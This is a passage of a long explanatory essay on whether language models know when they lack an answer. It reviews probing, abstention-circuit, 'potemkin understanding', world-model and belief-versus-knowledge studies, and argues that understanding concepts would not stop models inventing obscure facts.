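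Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching replies for stock phrases, so they may have included some replies that used such a phrase and then answered anyway. They also used pushes about twice the size of the model's own activity. In the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Kazei turned 87 per cent of wrong answers into abstentions with a very large push, but only 30 to 40 per cent with pushes no larger than the activity itself. He used different questions and a different direction, so the comparison is rough. Pushes of the smaller sizes in random directions produced abstentions in 3 to 20 per cent of cases, so the direction matters.

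Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a question about a passage that omits the fact. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

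Margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried some signal that these questions were unanswerable. But on average 27 per cent of unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced which parts of the model contributed to the margin. Support for answering built up through the first 80 per cent of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. Support for abstaining appeared late and was often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the parts that promote abstention by up to three times cut wrongful answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent.

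The idea of two opposing forces is probably too simple. Removing the parts that promote answering should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7 per cent of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4 per cent flipped the other way. The study also covers only unanswerable questions, whereas a question about Kalai's birthday has an answer that the model lacks.

Kazei thinks post-training determines which default a model has. Of the questions about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5 per cent and Qwen on about a third. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a training stage that teaches the model to abstain on questions it confidently gets wrong. Kazei says the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable, but Google's report on Gemma 2, as quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, says that examples of abstention improved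 factuality. His explanation would fit how quickly Google cut its models' hallucination rates in 2026. It also means that a circuit in Haiku from 2024 is weak evidence about how Claude Fable 5.2 decides whether to answer.

### Whether models know more than they say

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which started much of this research. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. Large models did fairly well at both, but their predictions of whether they would know the answer were less well calibrated on kinds of questions they hadn't been trained on.

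Later research examined whether a model's internal activity can hold information that its answer doesn't reflect. In one sense it plainly can, since the models that Hu and colleagues tested often named the wrong scientist despite having learned the deciding facts. Researchers still disagree about whether the model also contains a usable sign that its answer is wrong.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed the model its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and invited it to try again. It got 75.5 per cent right at first and 79.2 per cent on the second attempt. It judged 98 per cent of its right answers to be correct, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

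A probe predicted whether the model would endorse its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986. It was trained on the model's activity at the line break just after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. The best prediction from outside information, which combined stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens and whether the answer was right, reached 0.908. For wrong answers alone, the probe reached 0.958 and the outside prediction 0.715.

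Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model holds more information about its own accuracy than it reports. But the probe was predicting the model's verdict, and that verdict was wrong for most of the errors. The AUROC of 0.986 therefore shows that the verdict forms early, but not that the model recognised which answers were false. A better test of hidden knowledge is whether the probe can predict which errors the model will fix. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. The probe predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outside information did no better than chance. The probe's advantage was small, although it did better in a smaller model and on a different task.

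*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, August 2026) studied whether models fall back on vaguer statements when they don't know a name. Someone who knows only that Allan Peiper is an Australian cyclist can truthfully say he was born "in a region in Australia", without naming Victoria. The researchers used the Pythia models because anyone can search their training data and count how often a name appears. Real names typically appeared hundreds of times and invented ones twice at most.

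Probes distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes could predict whether the model was about to give a specific or a general answer. But the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both real and invented names. Larger models assigned a higher probability to a false specific answer than to a true general one.

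That isn't surprising, because the Pythia models are base models with no training to abstain or be vague. The study shows that pretraining produces the signal but doesn't teach the model to act on it, consistent with the evidence from Gemma 2.

In September 2026, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli showed in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that supposedly hidden knowledge may not be hidden very deeply. They gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of them did. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored exactly 50 per cent. A probe on its internal activity separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964.

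The researchers then looked at the scores the model gave to the tokens "YES" and "NO" just before it replied. "YES" usually led by more when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.887), so most of the information about validity had reached the output. But "YES" always scored higher than "NO", so the model accepted invalid conclusions too. Suppose "YES" leads by 3.6 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers "YES" to both because both leads are above zero, whereas a cut-off of about 2.9 would classify both correctly. Fitting a single cut-off of about that size raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on types of problem that the researchers hadn't used to set it. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

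| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written replies | AUROC of YES–NO difference | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008 at 8 billion parameters. The 8B model's replies were less accurate than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The base version of the smallest model already leaned towards "YES", so post-training didn't create the problem.

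Villuri and colleagues tested logic, where the model can work out the answer from the prompt. But no cut-off can recover a birthday that the model never learned. A second task, following directions on a grid, showed a similar limit. When the paths were too long for the smallest model to follow, neither the probe nor the output scores did much better than chance, because the model held almost no information about the right answer.

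### What a probe may be picking up

A probe that predicts right answers may be responding to the question rather than to what the model knows. If a model fails mostly on recent events, a probe can do well by detecting that the question mentions 2025. Kazei therefore compared his probes with classifiers given only the question's wording, topic and difficulty category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. On the obscure questions alone, it did 2.5 points worse.

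On PopQA, a public set of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei suspects the cause is Llama's extra training in when to abstain. If he is right, how well a model's activity predicts its accuracy depends on how the developer trained it as well as on how the activity is measured. Qwen3-1.7B graded every model's answers, including its own, which is a weakness, though its grades mostly matched those of a stricter grader with web search.

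The wording of the answer can mislead researchers too. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions in full, ten visible properties of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without examining the model's internal activity. Similarly, Srinivas and colleagues used fake names invented by another language model, so a probe might have learned to recognise that model's style. They matched the invented names to the backgrounds of the real ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

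A signal that works on one set of questions may also fail on another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched Gemma 2 for features that show whether a question is answerable. They trained on SQuAD, which pairs passages with questions they may or may not answer. On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were correct about 80 per cent of the time and linear probes about 90 per cent.

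They then tried the same features and probes on other kinds of question. Both did well on equations, where an unanswerable problem contains an undefined variable, but badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. On questions about the age of a celebrity or a stranger, a few of the features worked, but the linear probe did poorly. Combining several features didn't help. Gemma had good features for some of these other tasks, but training on SQuAD had not found them.

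This may be because "unanswerable" covers several different problems, such as a passage that omits a fact, an equation that lacks a value, or an unfamiliar name. Nothing obvious requires a model to represent all of these in the same way. The features that Ferrando and colleagues found worked across players, films, cities and songs, but the task was always to recognise a name. In Kazei's tests, the probe for Llama kept about 81 per cent of its advantage when he moved it to a different set of questions, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs.

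## Passing tests about a concept without understanding it

A probe trained on one set of questions can fail on another. Similarly, a few correct answers about a concept are, by themselves, weak evidence of how someone would answer the thousands of questions not on the exam. Teachers still rely on short exams because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, fairly regular ways. Language models may misunderstand it in quite different ways. If so, a model can pass an exam written for people and then make mistakes that few people who passed would make.

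### Why a short exam works for people

Suppose a pupil believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. Every haiku she writes will be wrong in the same way, so her teacher needs to see only one to spot the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation. It defines a concept as a set of rules that applies to many cases, such as "haiku", as opposed to a single fact, such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth.

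Let X be all the texts that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation that people actually hold, right or wrong. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which the following is true:

If f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

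So a person who gets all the keystone questions right must have the right interpretation, because no human misunderstanding gives the same answers.

Suppose people have only three ideas of what a haiku is: a poem with 5-7-5 syllables, a poem with 5-8-5 syllables, or any poem of three lines. A teacher shows pupils a 5-8-5 poem and asks if it is a haiku. Only pupils with the right idea will say no, so this one question is a keystone set. Now suppose a solver's idea of a haiku could be any subset of 1,000 poems. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and a right answer about one poem rules out only half of them.

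Nobody knows how varied language models' interpretations of concepts are. Keystone questions are a valid test of models if every interpretation a model might have is one that a person might have. Otherwise, a model can get every keystone question right and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and they call each question that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

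In the opening example of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers. That may be slightly too strong, because "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the other two lines. A careless person might have matched the wrong lines, though someone who had just explained the scheme would rarely do so.

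### Defining a concept and using it

The main experiment covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models each defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. They then tested how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

- In classifying, the model decided whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
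- In generating, it wrote an example under extra conditions, such as a theme of friendship, some dialogue and the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed an example so that it did or didn't fit, for instance by completing a haiku with a piece missing.

The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the first is on a different scale. Someone who guessed on yes-or-no questions would get half wrong, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make guessing score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got 27.5 per cent wrong and 72.5 per cent right. The other two are ordinary error rates, so the models got 60 per cent right on each. The table puts everything on the ordinary scale.

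| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Each model generated only about 30 examples, so chance could explain most of the differences in that column, but not the gap between Claude and Qwen. Results also varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Gemini and Qwen failed every generating task in game theory, while Claude passed every generating and editing task on psychological biases.

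Some of the tasks required more than a grasp of the concept. In one, the model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. An economics student could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake. For the psychological biases, the models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of three psychologists. The models did worst here, getting 31 to 41 per cent wrong, but experts may well disagree about whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism".

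### Models that contradict themselves

A model that gets a concept wrong might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the pupil who writes 5-8-5 haikus, or it might apply different ideas at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

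With the doubling removed, the models contradicted themselves 11 per cent of the time on average, but GPT-4o did so 32 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31 per cent. On game theory, Claude contradicted itself 52 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39 per cent of the generating tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so incoherence can't be the main reason for its mistakes. The researchers' conclusion that potemkins reflect a deeper incoherence fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1.

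A second procedure needs no human graders and works for any subject. Its steps are:

1. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and continues only if it is right.
2. It writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake in it.
4. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers, and every grade that doesn't match the intended one counts as a failure.

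In the published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

The average failure rate was 31 per cent (0.62 on the doubled scale), ranging from 18 per cent for Claude to 43 per cent for Gemini. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate, because the grader may also approve a wrong answer that the model believed was right. It is a lower bound only if every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. The grader had instructions to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct, so it may have rejected good answers with small flaws. A model could also fail by planting its mistake badly. These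 causes might explain why o3-mini had a failure rate of 33 per cent in this test, though it hardly ever contradicted itself in the first.

### Objections

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Teachers of introductory courses would probably agree. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and many of the models' failures are ones that students make too, not potemkins in the paper's own sense.

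The obvious way to settle this is to give the same tasks to people who can define the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't do so. They argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, which is convincing for the rhyme and less so for the payoff tables. The LessWrong post guesses that the human error rate would be below 20 to 30 per cent. But it halves the published figures for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only the one for classifying, so it understates the models' errors in generating and editing. (Gemini's score of 1.00 for generating in game theory means that it failed every time, not half the time.)

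The researchers considered whether one definition is too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they counted a model as having passed only if it also made a number of correct classifications, then checked whether it could answer ten more questions, all correctly. Stronger keystones improved the results only modestly. That is a strict test, since a model that got 90 per cent of such questions right would pass it only about 35 per cent of the time. Still, if a few correct uses were good evidence of understanding, the improvement should have been larger.

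The gap between reciting and applying concepts isn't limited to these 32. *CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and in most cases they gave the correct definition and properties. GPT-4o, for example, could restate the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations. Many mathematics students can also state concepts they can't apply, so this result supports the finding about models but doesn't show that they misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

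### Newer models

The original test used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models, so it's unclear how far the failure rates have fallen, though related tests provide partial evidence.

In June 2026, Mancoridis and Hitzig, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the test of self-contradiction to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and to 491 concepts from general, medical and financial exams. In each of twelve tests, a model produces something with a given property and then judges whether its own output has it. The score corrects for lucky agreement:

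Adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

The two tests closest to the 2025 procedure ask for a valid and an invalid example of a concept. Average scores were 0.89 and 0.67. If chance agreement is taken as one half, their mean of 0.78 corresponds to contradictions in 11 per cent of cases, the same as in 2025. The concepts and most of the models differed between the studies, so the matching rates don't mean that nothing has improved. GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the newer tests. The choice of concepts evidently matters a great deal, perhaps as much as the age of the model.

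In one of the harder tests, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer its own question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. With so few cases, neither score is clearly better than chance.

A model can be consistent and still unreliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with a collection of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and the more self-consistent models tended to repeat more of those mistakes. The comparison covers ten models, and the link became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests. A tendency to approve whatever it is shown could also make a model both consistent and prone to these mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't fully separated that tendency from consistency.

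Two other papers suggest that the gap persists in some areas. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models could tell when a technical term appeared in the wrong context but couldn't reliably judge definitions, and sometimes rejected correct ones. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models use what they recognise about other people's knowledge. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper can't know that the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but correctly answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about behaviour and judgement. Gaps on that benchmark ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. Help in the prompt or further training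 partly closed these gaps, so at least some failures occurred because the models didn't apply an ability they had.

### Learning the route or learning the map

Questions about rhyme and game theory are limited as tests because nobody can write down everything a model should know about these subjects. A city's streets are simpler. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models saw only the start, the destination and a string of directions such as "N" or "SW", not the map. They learned to choose a legal turn nearly 100 per cent of the time.

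A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a map of the board than it seems. Suppose a version of Connect 4 had seven columns and 1,000 rows, and play continued until the grid was full. A program that always picked a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns would rarely be full, yet it would have no information about the state of the board.

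Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two partial routes to the same destination have reached the same intersection, the same continuations should be legal after both. If they have reached different intersections, some continuation should be legal after only one of them. The taxi models did badly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a map from the models' routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models also failed to reach the destination when the researchers forced detours. The paper concludes that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

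Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of one of these models, trained on random journeys, and concluded nearly the opposite, that the model had a good map and used it. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the model's activity, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets. They also changed the taxi's position in the model's internal activity to put it next to its destination. For 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test, this made the model choose, in at least one case, the turn that would have completed the journey from there.

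The model failed when it lost track of its position on that map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the current position is weak, noise can activate the pattern for a different intersection, and the model then makes a turn that would be legal there. This confusion is usually harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The signal was weakest late in a long journey when the destination was still far away, which hardly ever happened in training. When the researchers removed the noise just before illegal turns, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure.

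They also reran the test with two routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the model's activity showed the correct intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The 2024 results still fairly describe how the model behaves, and it would be unwise to rely on it for real navigation. But its wrong turns were poor evidence that it had no map. It is less clear whether this also applies to the models trained on shortest routes, because Beckmann and colleagues mainly analyzed the random-journey model.

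### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler worked out the shape of planetary orbits in the seventeenth century, and Newton later explained them with a law that also covers much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned Newton's law. They trained a small model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

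They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. A model that had organised its knowledge of orbits around this law should pick up the new task from a few examples. Instead its predictions were poor. Software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers found a different law for each sample of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of the sun's mass and not on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same software recovered Newton's law.

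The comparison may not be quite fair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits may have contained too little information to work out m₂, which the comparison model was given. But missing masses don't explain why the force no longer depended sensibly on distance, since the model could easily have worked out the distance from the positions. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says it was still unclear why the law failed to emerge, and returns to that question.

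Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Training to predict the next move rewards a model for telling boards apart only when their legal moves differ. The taxi model likewise gave similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. A model can therefore learn only as much of a concept as its training task requires, and it takes a different task to reveal what the model hasn't learned.

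### Easy questions, every time

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind published a test of 544 questions that most people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The questions, some with pictures, come in groups of four close variants. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

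The researchers gave the exam to 18 models. On single attempts, the best five got 96 to 98 per cent right, and all five reached 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants of a question, the five averaged 85.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. One model outside the top five scored 18.6 per cent.

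Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time and makes random mistakes will get four answers in a row right only 92 per cent of the time. A person who understands counting but occasionally miscounts mugs would show the same kind of drop.

The selection of questions also makes the models look worse than they would on easy questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had answered it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would seem absurd. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Most of the remaining mistakes are therefore better evidence of weak visual perception than of missing concepts. The exam shows that the leading models can nearly always solve these problems, but that a user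 still can't count on them to do so every time.

### What would count as understanding

Researchers disagree about what these results mean, partly because they disagree about what understanding is. When Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 language researchers in 2022, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

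In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, can't learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language that a speaker intends to communicate, and such a system has access only to the form. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and eventually impersonates one of them. It does well with small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

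The taxi model somewhat weakens this argument, since it trained only on strings of symbols and still learned an accurate map. Bender and Koller could reply that it learned only how the symbols relate to each other, not how any of them connect to actual streets. That seems right, but a good map of those relations is most of what a navigator needs, and far more than an octopus repeating small talk would have. Today's leading models also learn from images and from whether the code they write works, so the argument no longer covers all of their training.

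The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead judges understanding by how reliably a system handles unfamiliar situations. In 2023 she and her colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of puzzles grouped by concept, such as inside and outside. A solver who has grasped the concept should solve the variations too, but one who has found a shortcut probably won't. By this standard, potemkins and illegal turns count directly against understanding, whatever is happening inside the model. The standard is practical, because users depend on what a model does. But it doesn't specify how unusual a situation must be before failure is excusable, and people often fail to apply what they know in unfamiliar settings. It also implies that understanding can grow, so a conclusion about GPT-4o doesn't automatically apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

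On a third view, understanding lies in a model's internal structure and comes in degrees. In 2025 Pierre Beckmann and the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who both also worked on the later taxi study, proposed three levels. At the lowest, a model has a feature that responds to many different appearances of the same thing. At the next, it connects such features to represent facts about the world and tracks changes. At the highest, it has found a compact principle that replaces many separately memorised facts. The taxi model seems to reach the second level, while the orbit model shows no sign of reaching the third for gravity.

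But a model can contain a good representation without using it. The smallest Qwen model in Villuri and colleagues' logic test carried clear information about which conclusions were valid, yet answered "YES" to all of them. Beckmann and colleagues accept this point. They regard learning a map and navigating by it as separate achievements, and they think neither good answers nor good representations are enough to settle how a model understands its world. GPT-4o may therefore have had a good representation of rhyme when it wrote "soft". Mancoridis and colleagues tested only its answers, so finding out would require recording the activity inside a model as it fills the gap, much as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi.

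## Whether understanding concepts would stop false statements

Most people would expect a future model to invent less if it had none of the gaps between defining a concept and using it that Mancoridis and colleagues found, and there is a decent argument for this. A system that understands a concept can work out what follows from it, and so answer questions it has never seen. It can catch many of its own mistakes by detecting when a statement contradicts something it already accepts. It can also tell when a question falls outside what it understands, because part of understanding a concept is recognizing which questions the concept leaves open. On this view, models state falsehoods confidently because they have learned concepts shallowly, and understanding those concepts deeply would be enough to make them say "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

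These abilities would prevent plenty of false statements. But none of them tells a system whether it has memorised a particular stranger's birthday.

### What a concept settles

Once a model has learned how the calendar works, its errors about which weekday a date falls on should disappear more or less together. For example, 15 June fell on a Monday in 2026, and anyone who understands the calendar can work out that it will fall on a Thursday in 2028. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so the date moves on by one weekday, to Tuesday in 2027. The following twelve months include a 29 February, so it moves on by two. A model that has learned this rule can also answer for 2428, provided it knows how century years work.

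Understanding the calendar helps much less with Kalai's birthday. Thirty-one days and twelve months make 372 combinations, and the calendar rules out six of them, such as 30 February and 31 June. That raises the chance of guessing right from 1 in 372 to 1 in 366. Understanding birthdays better won't raise it further, because no concept implies a stranger's date of birth. Mancoridis and colleagues count Lincoln's birth year as a fact, not a concept, so a model could have no potemkins and still get that year wrong.

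Checking for contradictions doesn't help much either. Let K be everything the system accepts. The check rejects a statement s if K implies that s is false, but if K implies neither s nor its opposite, both pass. For someone who knows nothing about Kalai, all 365 wrong dates pass. "Born on 15 June" fails only if K contains something more, such as the fact that his birthday is in autumn. The check works well where facts are tightly connected, as in a proof or a well-documented life, but an obscure fact has few others to clash with. (A system that compared several of its own answers could catch cases like DeepSeek-V3's three dates.)

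Understanding concepts looks more promising as a way to recognise questions that nobody could answer from the information given. A system that understands the relevant concept can do this without examining its own memory. For example, if it understands secure ciphers, it can conclude that nobody without the key can read an encrypted message. If it understands averages, it can see that the blackboard problem in Shi and colleagues' study has many solutions.

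A birthday is different because somebody does know it. A system that understands birthdays can reason that everyone has one, that nobody can derive the date, and that it can know Kalai's only if its training text contained it. But it can't use that understanding to determine whether it remembers the date, because it would understand birthdays equally well either way. People can fail at this point too. Many patients who confabulate know what a holiday is, yet describe one they never took.

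### Which errors would go

The table sorts false statements by what better understanding could do about them.

| Source of the error | Example | What better understanding could do |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the model hasn't learned | Counting three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Remove the error, even for new words |
| A known fact the model doesn't use | Naming Einstein when the description excludes relativity | Remove much of the error |
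| A mistake in the training text | Saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Remove it if other knowledge rules it out |
| A question nobody could answer | Decrypting a message without the key | Show that the right reply is to abstain |
| An arbitrary fact the model never learned | Giving a stranger's birthday | Rule out a few impossible answers |

A model that understood optics could reject the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, however many web pages repeated it. The wall is less than 10 metres wide along most of its length, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. At that distance, a width of 10 metres covers an angle of about 0.00000003 radians. The eye can separate details down to roughly 0.0003 radians, so the wall is about ten thousand times too narrow to see. But the model couldn't use a calculation like this to detect that a web page gives the wrong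 birthday for an obscure person.

The record in late 2026 broadly fits this division. AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, where the answers follow from definitions and axioms. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, the best-informed model on AA-Omniscience, gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. The comparison is loose, because the systems that found the proofs may not be the ones tested. Researchers can also use a program to check proofs and discard failed attempts before anyone sees them. Some of Fable's wrong answers may have been sensible guesses. Still, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had the third-lowest hallucination rate, which would be surprising if abstaining came from deep understanding.

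One could defend the claim that understanding concepts would stop false statements by saying that none of these models truly understands anything, but "understanding" would then have to mean something that isn't needed to prove a famous theorem.

### The concept of knowledge

The concept of knowledge might be an exception. A system that understood what it is to know something, and applied that to itself, could recognize whether it knows a particular person's birthday, which takes more than understanding what a birthday is. Researchers have tested parts of this ability.

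*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested how 15 models handled belief, knowledge and fact. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. Some questions ask only whether a statement is true. In others, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just said they believe it.

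Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) compares models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, with GPT-4o and later models. On average, the newer group correctly judged 91.1 per cent of true statements and 91.5 per cent of false ones. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the older models' 38.6 per cent. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes"), falsehood reduced the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent for the older ones.

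It would be odd for a model to have the concept of belief for Mary but not for the user. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) offer a better explanation: models check whether the claim is true instead of answering the question. They tested ten open models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, and varied the verb. With "believe", accuracy was 28 points lower on false claims than on true ones. With "vaguely remember", it was 50 points lower, and with "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

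They also added an instruction about fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the claim | 37.2% |
| The model may check the claim | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the claim | 80.7% |

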